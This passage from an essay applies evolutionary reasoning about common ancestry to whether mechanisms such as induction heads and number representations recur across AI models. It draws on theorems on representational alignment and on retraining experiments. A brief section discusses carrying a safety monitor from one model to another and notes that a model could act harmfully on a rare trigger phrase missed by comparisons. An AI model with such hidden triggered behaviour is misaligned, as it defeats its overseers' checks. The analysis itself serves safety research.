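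Pretraining an AI model from random weights is close to a redraw, while lightly fine-tuning copied weights is close to no redraw. Induction heads appear in nearly every sufficiently deep transformer trained on ordinary text, so *p* and the ratio are both near 1 for them, and Darwin's verdict fits them well. Suppose, however, that the induction head is the seventh of sixteen heads in its layer in both models. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so *p* for that detail is 1/16, and the ratio for copied weights is about 16. Ratios for independent traits multiply, so three such matches would give a ratio of about 4,100.

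Sober (2024) points out in *Common Ancestry* that if matches favor common ancestry, mismatches must count against it. For a trait with two states, the model above gives a mismatch a ratio of 1 − e^(−2*rt*), which is 0.63 at *rt* = 0.5 and doesn't depend on *p*. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence against an old common ancestor but strong evidence against a recent one.

### Which useful traits are good evidence

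Selection affects these ratios in two ways. *Directional selection* pushes lineages toward a trait or away from it. Suppose an ancestor had the trait with probability 0.1 and *rt* = 0.5. If the trait evolved by chance alone (drift), Sober and Steel's formulas give a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The ratio falls to 1.2 if selection favors the trait so strongly that 90% of lineages would have it in the long run, and rises to 8.9 if selection works against it so that only 1% would. In their model, harmful similarities are generally better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones, which are better than useful ones.

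*Stabilizing selection* keeps a lineage as it is. Sober and Steel represent it by leaving *p* unchanged and lowering *r*, so descendants keep their ancestor's traits for longer. A match is then stronger evidence of common ancestry than under drift. If the trait has *k* equally probable states and changes twice as fast under drift, stabilizing selection can multiply the likelihood ratio by at most (√*k* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for a hundred states.

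This is arguably why the genetic code is such good evidence. Many different codes would presumably work, so any particular one has a small *p*. But once an organism's proteins depend on a code, almost any change to it would damage many of them at once, so *r* is very low as well. A language model's tokenizer is similar. It assigns a number to every token, and almost any numbering would do, but a model trained with one numbering can't switch to another without relearning what the numbers mean. Every model needs some numbering, but if two models number 50,000 tokens identically, the numbering almost certainly has a common source. An indispensable trait can therefore still have a low *p* if many alternatives would have worked as well.

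At the other extreme, selection could be so powerful that it dictated every trait. Sober and Orzack, in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection*, credit Darwin with noticing that this would undercut inferences about common ancestry. In the formula, *p* would approach 1 and so would the ratio, however closely the species are related.

Knowledge of ancestry can in turn help identify what selection did. Some naturalists thought that mammals have gaps between the plates of their skulls because the gaps help the young pass through the birth canal. Darwin replied that young birds and reptiles have the gaps too, though they only have to get out of an egg. As Sober reconstructs the argument, the simplest history is that the common ancestor had the gaps before live birth evolved, so they did not evolve to make live birth easier. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuned models. Base models have induction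 heads before they are tuned for conversation, so that tuning did not produce the heads, though it may help maintain them.

Helgeson (2014), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, objects that the general result covers only exact matches, which are rare outside simple yes-or-no traits. He considers a bone that measures 1 cm in one species and 4 cm in another. On his assumptions about the rate of change, this difference is almost no evidence either way if such a bone could be anything from 1 to 10 cm long. It favors separate ancestry if the maximum is 5 cm and common ancestry if the maximum is 15 cm. Nobody knows the true range, and the conclusion also depends on how much change has happened since the lineages began.

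The objection is serious for AI mechanisms. Nobody has a list of all the circuits that could copy from context, so any value of *p* for a particular circuit is partly a guess. The value of *p* also depends on how the circuit is described. "Looks up what followed last time" may have a *p* close to 1, whereas "a previous-token head in layer 3 feeding an induction head in layer 5" has a much lower one. The broad description is therefore weaker evidence of ancestry, though it is safer to predict in a new system.

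### From ancestry to prediction

Sober and Steel built their model to test hypotheses about ancestry in biology. Applying it to future AI systems is only an illustration, and the values of *p* and *r* here are invented. Let *p* now be the chance that a lineage acquires a mechanism without inheriting it, given its task and constraints. Suppose an existing model has the mechanism, and a descendant is *t* units of time away from it. With probability e^(−*rt*) there has been no redraw and the descendant still has the mechanism. Otherwise it has the mechanism with probability *p*. Together these give

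*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*rt*).

A system without that ancestor has the mechanism with probability *p*. Descent adds only the second term, (1 − *p*)e^(−*rt*), which does not apply to a new lineage.

| Chance without inheritance | Descendant, at *rt* = 0.1 | New lineage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2 | 92.4% | 20% | 72.4 points |
| *p* = 0.95 | 99.5% | 95% | 4.5 points |

Someone who examined only close descendants would find the mechanism in more than nine out of ten models in both cases, and could easily conclude that it was bound to appear in any model. That would be roughly right in one case, but in the other, four out of five new lineages would lack it. Prevalence within a family is therefore very weak evidence about *p*, which is needed to make predictions about a new lineage.

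### Why relatives count for less

To estimate *p*, we need lineages that could have turned out differently. Suppose we treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), then examine *n* independent lineages and find the mechanism in all of them. We then weight each value of *p* in proportion to *p*^*n*. The average of *p* under these weights is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is also the probability that the next independent lineage has the mechanism. This is Laplace's *rule of succession* when every trial succeeds. Ten independent lineages give 11/12, or about 92%.

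Now suppose that the ten models are exact copies of one model from a single training run. If one has the mechanism, the other nine must have it too, so the ten count as one observation and the estimate is 2/3.

Most collections of models fall somewhere in between. Suppose any two of *n* models have the same correlation *c* with respect to the mechanism. The average over the models is then as precise as an average over

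*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With *c* = 0 it equals *n*, and with *c* = 1 it is 1. In Sober and Steel's model, two lineages that split *t* units of time ago have a correlation of e^(−2*rt*), the same quantity that appears in the likelihood ratio. Ten models that all branched from one source at *rt* = 0.5 have *c* = 0.37, so they are worth about 2.3 independent lineages. Even a thousand such models would be worth only about 2.7, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*c*.

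Putting 2.3 into the rule of succession gives a 77% chance that a new lineage has the mechanism. This is only an approximation, because the formula that produced 2.3 is about the precision of an average. The full calculation for ten such models, all with the mechanism, gives 84%. Several of them have probably redrawn the trait since the split, and none lost it, which is evidence that *p* is high.

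Biologists have the same problem. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated how much information related species give about the ancestral value of a trait that drifts gradually. The effective sample size was 5.54 for the flower diameter of 25 plant species and 6.11 for a tree of 49 mammal species. Adding species to a tree can't raise the effective sample size above *kT*/*t*, where *k* is the number of branches that leave the root, *t* is now the length of the shortest of these branches, and *T* is the distance from the root to the present. If a hundred models were fine-tuned from each of three base models, and nearly all of the change happened before the fine-tuning, this bound would be only slightly above three. Choosing species well helps more than adding relatives. In both of Ané's trees, 15 carefully selected species were nearly as informative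 as the full set.

The limit is stricter for traits that are either present or absent. In *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, Bartoszek (2015) repeats a point from earlier biologists that the effective sample cannot be larger than the number of independent evolutionary changes, however many species we observe. If a trait arose once and every living species inherited it, we have one observation. By this standard, a thousand fine-tuned copies of a model contribute one origin of the induction circuit. Separately pretrained models contribute more because gradient descent had to build the circuit again each time, but because they share code and data, each counts as less than one independent observation.

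AI researchers have also applied the effective sample size to language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so together they were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

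More models don't necessarily help. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels for recovering how people's opinions were distributed, and 4.2 to 6.5 by a measure of how varied the judges' errors were. The effective size of a set of models therefore depends on what one wants to estimate.

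These correlations concern errors on particular questions, so 0.391 can't be used as the value of *c* for a circuit. They also don't measure ancestry, because two models can make the same mistake either by inheriting it or by developing it separately in response to the task. If the models converged, discounting them as relatives would discard some of the evidence for convergence.

### When the new lineage faces different conditions

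All of these estimates assume that the new lineage has the same *p* as the old ones, which means that it faces the same task and constraints. The work on induction heads shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose ten independent runs on very repetitive text all produce induction heads. The rule of succession gives 11/12 for the next run. But if, in the next run's text, a token pair's first member recurs at one position in ten and the same token follows only 20% of the time, the text falls below the boundary of about 37% that Aoyama and colleagues found in small transformers, and the heads probably won't form. The 11/12 estimate applies only to runs on text like that of the first ten.

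Architecture can have the same effect, as in one-layer transformers and Godey and Artzi's pointer models. Someone who predicted that the pointer models would copy from context in the usual way would have been right that they copy but mostly wrong about how.

We can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new lineage faces the same conditions as ten independent lineages that all have the mechanism, and that under different conditions its chance of acquiring the mechanism is only 20%. The estimate is then 0.6 × 11/12 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 63%. If we examined a million more lineages under the old conditions and found the mechanism in every one, the estimate would rise only to 68%. Systems trained under the old conditions, including ten runs that differ only in their seeds, can't reduce the remaining uncertainty about whether the new lineage faces the same conditions.

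Evidence from varied conditions helps predict whether a new system will form a mechanism, and so does knowing why the mechanism forms. Laplace calculated the odds of another sunrise after 5,000 years without a failure, and added that they are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Similarly, someone who understood how a task and an architecture lead to a mechanism could work out whether a new system would form it, even if no earlier system had faced the same conditions.

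## Mathematical results on when a task forces one solution

Several theorems are attempts at this kind of understanding. They derive something about a system's internal workings from what it can do, whether or not it is related to any other system. Such a theorem would apply to a new lineage as well as an old one, if the new lineage met its assumptions. The theorems differ in how much they assume and in how closely they imply two systems must match.

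### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, asked when a network trained on a task should resemble a brain that performs the same task. Their answer, the *contravariance principle*, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background. Far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, so one that can is more likely to work like a monkey's visual system.

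Cao and Yamins, who describe their principle as a tautology, call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, but a smaller set can be just as varied. Suppose five kinds of network solve B, and we can arrange them in a row so that neighbors are similar. If only the two at the ends solve A, the harder task has fewer solutions, but they are the two least alike. The claim that hard tasks leave similar solutions therefore needs a separate argument.

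Cao and Yamins also accept that history can produce the same pattern as a hard task. When several solutions are possible, a lineage can find one by accident and pass it on to its descendants.

### What a capable agent has to know

It is easier to prove what information a capable system must hold than how it must hold it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals in an environment with finitely many states. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can watch its choices can work out how the environment behaves. To estimate the probability *p* that a certain action has a certain result, they proceed as follows:

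1. They give the agent an either-or goal. It must try the action many times and get the result either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its opening move commits it to one of the two.
2. They repeat this with different values of *k*. A competent agent tends to pick the likelier option, so its choice switches when *k* is close to the number of results it should expect.
3. They divide that value of *k* by the number of tries to estimate *p*.

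The estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. Long-range competence therefore requires accurate knowledge of *p*, but an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need it, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about *p*.

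Richens and colleagues also tested agents that, like real ones, broke the assumption of success at every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

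Earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps performing well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned which variables influence which, and how strongly. The theorem covers tasks such as classification, where the agent's decision does not alter the facts that determine its score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in its causal model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

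All of these results concern information and don't determine which circuit holds it. The procedure for estimating *p* uses only the agent's choices, so it would give the same estimate for an enormous lookup table that made the same choices, even though the table would share no circuits with a neural network. Richens and colleagues caution that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model of the world, not that the agent uses this model to plan. Some related theorems establish even less. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) shows that we *can* interpret a successful controller as having a model of its environment, but a different interpretation with a simpler model might fit it better.

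*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) compares the memories of two agents, testing each with bets on what will happen next. Suppose an event follows one history 80% of the time and another history 20% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way after both. If it always bets on the event, it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it wins 20% of the time when it could have won 80%. Relative to the best possible score, it loses nothing after the first history and 75% after the second, an average of 37.5%. An agent with a small average loss must therefore have different memories after the two histories.

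Nayebi then assumes that each agent is *minimal*, meaning that its memory makes no distinctions beyond those that the bets require. Two minimal agents whose losses on the same bets shrink to zero must have equivalent memories. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are their memory states, there are functions φ and ψ such that

*M*₁ = φ(*M*₂) and *M*₂ = ψ(*M*₁).

The two memories are thus relabelings of each other. This result depends on both success and the assumption of minimality. Success prevents an agent from merging histories that it needs to tell apart, and minimality rules out any extra distinctions.

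### From the same information to the same units

A relabeling can be arbitrarily complicated. An encrypted file is a relabeling of the original, but a program that reads the original can't read the encrypted version. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a closer match for particular kinds of network. In these networks, each unit takes a weighted sum *z* of the activity in the layer below and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, for example ReLU, which is max(0, *z*). They use these definitions:

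- A *task* is a set of inputs with a loss function that scores the network's outputs. A network solves the task if its loss is at most ε.
- Networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if *z*ᴮ = *Tz*ᴬ + *a* for every input in the task, where the matrix *T* and the vector *a* are fixed and the map loses no information.
- They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own partner in B whose *z* is the same up to a constant factor.
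- A ReLU unit is *used* if the task's inputs push its *z* across zero and the next layer reads its output.
- The difficulty of the task for a layer, *m*(ε), is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the given design can solve the task.
- A layer is *minimal*, roughly, if its units compute distinguishable functions and none is redundant.

Suppose that A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and that A solves the task. If the earlier layer of A has *d* units, the share of them with an exact partner in B is at least

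*m*(ε) / *d*.

If the task forces a layer of 1,000 units to use 700, at least 70% of the units have partners in the other network. This is because ReLU has a kink at zero, where its output stops being flat and starts to rise. A linear map can stretch and mix signals but cannot remove a kink. If linear maps connect the two networks both before and after the ReLU, the kinks must occur at the same inputs in both networks, and each kink identifies a unit.

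This theorem assumes weak alignment at both layers, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a second one, which they call *zippering*. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers too. There are exceptions, but randomly drawn weights would produce one with probability zero. The proof works backward through the network, one layer at a time. Nayebi's earlier result allowed any relabeling, whereas this one matches individual units.

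Real networks never match exactly, so there is also a version with errors. Let *e* be the mismatch at the last layer and θ the accuracy we demand of a match between units. Let *L* be the most that one backward step can multiply a mismatch, taken here to be the same at each step. After *j* steps back, the share of matching units is at least

1 − *e*²*L*²ʲ / ((1 − θ)²*d*).

Suppose *d* = 1,000, θ = 0.9 and *L* = 2 (an invented value). One step back, the formula guarantees some matches as long as *e* is below about 1.6. Ten steps back, *e* has to be below about 0.003. Deep networks may match better than this, but the theorem guarantees little about their early layers unless the last layers agree almost perfectly or *L* is small. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for standard architectures.

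### Swapping two neurons

Strong alignment ignores the order in which units are stored. Consider a network with one input *x* and two hidden units:

*f*(*x*) = 1 × max(0, 2*x*) + 5 × max(0, −*x*).

Its incoming weights are (2, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 5). If we swap the two units, the incoming weights become (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights (5, 1). All four weights have changed, but the network still gives the same output for every input, including 6 for *x* = 3 and 15 for *x* = −3. Hidden units thus have the same *permutation symmetry* as the attention heads in a layer, and ten of them have about 3.6 million equivalent orderings.

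Standard training methods don't favor any one ordering of a network's hidden units. If we swap two units before training, along with their initial weights, the same training produces the same network with those units swapped. So if two models start from separate random weights, their matching units should be in the same order only by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test for shared ancestry. The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same positions.

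They applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, and identified all 69 pairs that shared ancestral weights. For Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendants, including one trained on another 750 billion tokens, the probability of such a close match by chance was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. For Llama 2 and unrelated models, the probabilities ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, as expected if there were no connection.

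Comparing the models' outputs was much less informative than comparing their weights. CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2, but its output probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design and data but different initial weights and data order. After up to 18 billion tokens, the order of their units still showed no match. Matching weights are therefore evidence of descent, unlike matching functions.

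The test detects only descent through copied weights. A student that started from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if the teacher wrote its training data. A negative result therefore rules out copied weights, but the models may still have inherited a mechanism through text. A developer could also hide copied weights by shuffling the units, though Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still detects them.

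### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

Nobody has shown that large trained networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio *m*(ε)/*d* to be moderate or high because larger language models keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the additional units are useful. To measure the ratio, researchers would have to narrow or prune the layers and see how far performance falls. But the ordinary transformers in Godey and Artzi's study each had many induction heads, which looks more like redundancy than minimality, although heads with the same function need not be exact duplicates. Widening a layer also weakens the guarantee, since a task that requires 700 units fixes 70% of a layer of 1,000 but only 7% of a layer of 10,000.

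The theorems also need the two systems to have the same task, and two developers never set quite the same one. Both may train their models to predict the next token, but they mix their text differently and fine-tune for different purposes. If they use different tokenizers, their models don't even choose among the same outputs. Part of Nayebi's result survives when the tasks merely overlap, because any two agents that do well on the shared part must both make the distinctions it requires. Each may make others as well, so their memories need not be relabelings of each other. (The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models of the same world come to represent it alike even when their tasks differ, rests mostly on measurements so far.)

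Low loss on the same task may not be enough to force one solution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that score each possible output *y* for an input *x* by multiplying a representation of *x* with a vector for *y*, as language models do at their last step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, a linear map connects their representations. But if the probabilities are only nearly equal, the representations can be entirely different.

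For example, two image classifiers might both be 99.99% sure that a picture shows a dog, but one gives most of the remaining probability to "cat" and the other to "truck". This difference hardly affects the loss, but the first model may represent dogs as close to cats and the second as close to trucks. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The problem may be milder for language models, because text is usually less predictable than image labels. Still, the zippering theorem starts from weak alignment at the last layer, and two networks can both solve a task almost perfectly without being aligned in this way.

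*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, developed several distinct internal structures when trained with the same task and loss function. This is compatible with contravariance if the task was easy. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the computations of recurrent networks more similar across seeds, even as their weights became more different.

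Trained networks can agree on a solution that the task does not force. In one standard task, a network has to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on context. Trained networks consistently store the running total along one of two lines of stable states. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that solves the task without them. The usual solution is therefore common partly because ordinary training tends to find it. A new lineage trained by a different method might learn a different solution.

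### Which systems the proofs cover

The results that fix more of a system's internal structure apply to fewer systems.

| Result | Systems covered | What the result fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Agents of any architecture that succeed at many long goals | Knowledge of how the environment responds to actions |
| Richens and Everitt | Agents of any architecture that adapt to many changes | Knowledge of causes |
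| Nayebi | Agents of any architecture with minimal memory and the same tests | Memory states, up to relabeling |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Models with the output step described above and identical probabilities | The final representation, up to a linear map |
| Yamins and Nayebi | Minimal networks with ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU) | Individual units, up to order and scale |

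Yamins and Nayebi also extend their theorems to transformers with these units. Attention heads match, and so do the hidden units of the block that processes each position separately. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that connects the layers, matches only weakly, so its individual entries need not correspond. Many current language models, including the Llama family, use gated units that multiply two signals, so the proofs for ReLU and softplus do not apply to them directly. Yamins and Nayebi expect the core ideas to apply to several other designs.

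### Carrying a safety finding across

Suppose a monitor computes a weighted sum of model A's internal activity at one layer and raises an alarm when the sum is too high. If model B is weakly aligned with A at that layer, some weighted sum of B's activity, plus a constant, equals A's sum. Engineers can find the new weights by running both models on the same inputs, so they need access to both. Weak alignment is therefore enough to transfer this monitor, even in the residual stream. If the two models are only relabelings of each other, the monitor for B may have to be arbitrarily complicated.

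Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a match between two systems means little if the map between them is unrestricted. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the activity mapped to one variable with activity from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network pass this test for any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights scored perfectly on the test even though they could not do the task. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which they don't always do.

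Nayebi's relabelings have more content than this, because he derives them from good performance. But his theorem does not limit how complex they can be. It can therefore support the claim that a future agent will distinguish two situations, but it does not show how to read that distinction from the agent's activity.

Weak and strong alignment also hold only for inputs that belong to the task. Two models could match on all ordinary text while one of them behaves harmfully when given a rare phrase that the comparison left out. The theorems give no reason to expect a finding about that behavior to apply to the other model.

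## Experiments that retrain models with one ingredient changed

Few trained networks clearly meet the assumptions of these theorems, but researchers can test what a mechanism depends on. They train one model from random weights, train another with one ingredient changed, and check whether the same mechanism forms in both. The ingredient can be the data, the architecture, the tokenizer, the optimizer (the rule that uses each batch's errors to update the weights), or the seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data).

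No weights pass between the models, so copied weights can't explain a match. If the mechanism disappears when an ingredient changes, that ingredient mattered, at least in combination with the others. If the mechanism still forms, the ingredients that stayed the same were enough to produce it, but the experiment doesn't show which of them did. For example, two models that differ only in random seed could share a mechanism because of their data or their architecture.

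### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, changed the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer in turn to learn what determines how models represent numbers. A language model starts by replacing each token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The tokenizer of the Llama-3 models has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so we can follow the embedding *e*(*n*) as *n* counts upward. In many models, part of it repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues measure repetition with period *T* by the Fourier coefficient

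*F* = (1/√*N*) Σ *e*(*n*) exp(−2π*in*/*T*),

where the sum runs over all *N* = 1,000 numbers. If the squared length of *F* (its *power*) is much greater than for nearby periods, the embeddings have a *Fourier spike* at *T*.

Every pretrained model examined had spikes at 2, 5 and 10. The models included Mamba, transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and the older methods GloVe and FastText, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words around it. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write 50 and 100 more often than 53 and 107.

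A model that does arithmetic needs more than repetition. It has to tell numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 4, and this is easiest if weighted sums of the embedding separate them. Fu and colleagues therefore trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute one weighted sum for each possible remainder after division by *T* and choose the remainder with the highest. For *T* = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for *T* = 2 it distinguishes odd from even. They score a probe by

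(accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*),

so random guessing gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 100%. A score of 85.4% for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Fu and colleagues prove that Fourier power is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. If Φ is the total power at period *T* and its harmonics (*T*/2, *T*/3 and so on), then Φ/*N* equals the average squared distance between the mean embedding of each remainder group and the overall mean. When Φ is zero, all the groups have the same mean, and a probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they mainly use, does no better than chance. They state this for every linear classifier, but it is false for some. For example, if the numbers 0 and 2 have the embedding 0, while 1 and 3 have the embeddings −1 and 1, then Φ is zero for period 2, yet the rule "odd if above 0.5" classifies three of the four numbers correctly.

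To show that power is not sufficient, they construct embeddings that consist of a single number:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit).

Here Φ for period 10 depends only on *A*, so changing *B* does not affect it. With *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.03, numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and numbers ending in 4 between 20 and 23, so a probe separates them easily. With the same *A* and *B* = 31, numbers ending in 3 stretch from 15 to 3,084 and numbers ending in 4 from 20 to 3,089. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten stretches, each with a nearly even mix of last digits, so it gets only about 11% right.

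### The same spikes with and without usable remainders

This happens in trained models too. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer scored 96% for odd versus even and 85% for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of the text as Mamba does, scored 95% and 78%. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance for every remainder, although its power at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the variation hid the differences between digits. Its best ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, a measure of separability, was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

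The models had converged on a surface feature, but only some had it in a usable form. The LSTM and the transformer would seem to represent numbers alike if one compared only their Fourier spectra. Fu and colleagues point out that several earlier studies had inferred modular structure from spectra.

To find out where the usable form comes from, the experiments retrained the same transformer architecture with particular kinds of information removed from its training. The spikes appeared after every change, but the probe scores fell after at least some of them.

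| Change to training | What it removes | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | All interaction between numbers | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0% |
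| Windows of 8 tokens | More context | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | More context | 47.4% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All context except one neighbor | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus | The link between numbers and the text around them | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | Everything except frequency | About 0% |

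Frequencies alone were enough to produce the spikes, but the usable form drew on several sources of information. A model that saw only one number at a time could still learn from the surrounding words, and scored 45%. A model trained with the numbers swapped could learn only from the order in which numbers follow one another, and scored 28.8%. Any large collection of ordinary text contains both kinds of information, so they count as selection pressure rather than a peculiarity of one corpus.

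### Architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

The LSTM was trained on the same text as the transformer, so a difference in training text can't explain its failure. When Fu and colleagues added *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output, the LSTM's scores rose to 85% for odd versus even and 39% for the last digit. Reducing the original LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not improve its scores, so having too many layers was not the cause. Comparing the LSTM with and without residual connections is more informative than comparing it with the transformer, because those two models also differed in the number of parameters outside the embeddings (101 million against 189 million) and in several other settings.

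The effect of the optimizer depended on the architecture. Muon, a recent optimizer, gave better last-digit scores than the more common AdamW in the transformer (85.4% against 72.1%) and in Gated DeltaNet (77.8% against 69.7%). AdamW did better in Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba (80.1% against 76.7%). Testing the optimizers on only one of these architectures could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

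Models can also learn the usable form without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three, and the model had to produce the sum one group at a time. Each group is the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. For example, 734 + 512 is 1,246, so the last group is 246, with 1 carried over. With either optimizer, these models separated the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

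When every sum stayed below 1,000, each number was a single token, so nothing carried from one token to another. The models trained with Muon then had spikes at unrelated periods, and their probe scores stayed near chance. One of the two models trained with AdamW eventually learned to add pairs it had not seen, but the other never did. Similarly, in six-digit addition, the usable form appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

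The remainders also depended on the numeral system. Models that added in base 15 separated the remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while models that added in base 16 separated none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how the problems split. A problem modulo 15 splits into independent problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, but 16 is a power of two and does not split this way. The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore seem to come from humans counting in tens, and a new lineage that learned arithmetic in another base would probably have different periods.

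Some evidence suggests that the usable form helps with arithmetic. The transformer trained on unaltered text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained with random numbers. But random numbers also remove everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the difference in probe scores may not explain the faster learning.

### Changing only the seed

Trott tested whether models that differ only in their seed come out nearly the same. He looked at previous-token heads, one half of the induction circuit, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each attention head, he calculated the average share of attention that went from each token in ten English stories to the token just before it.

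Strong previous-token heads appeared around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, so the shared starting point is better evidence of regular timing than these correlations. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and ended with more sharply focused ones. The heads' position was less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

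All of these models were trained on the same data with the same batch size, so the shared timing may not hold for models from other developers. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and did not remove them to test what they contribute to the predictions.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads in a model instead of one type. They trained small GPT-style transformers in 26 configurations, training each configuration 50 times if it had 2, 4 or 8 layers and five times if it had 12. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of every other model for the head with the most similar attention pattern on 100 prompts. A head's *stability* is the average similarity of these matches, and a stability of 1 means that every retrained model had a head with the same pattern.

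In a model with 8 layers, stability averaged 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop was larger in models with more layers and for longer prompts. A score of 0.70 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and choosing the best match from a whole layer raises the score further.

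Two results from Bali and colleagues give more reason to hope that the same mechanisms will reappear when models are retrained. Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the heads in deeper models clearly more stable while barely changing how well the models predicted text. The residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, was also more similar between seeds than the heads were, though they had to use a different measure for it. Models trained separately may therefore distribute computations differently among their heads and still produce similar combined results.

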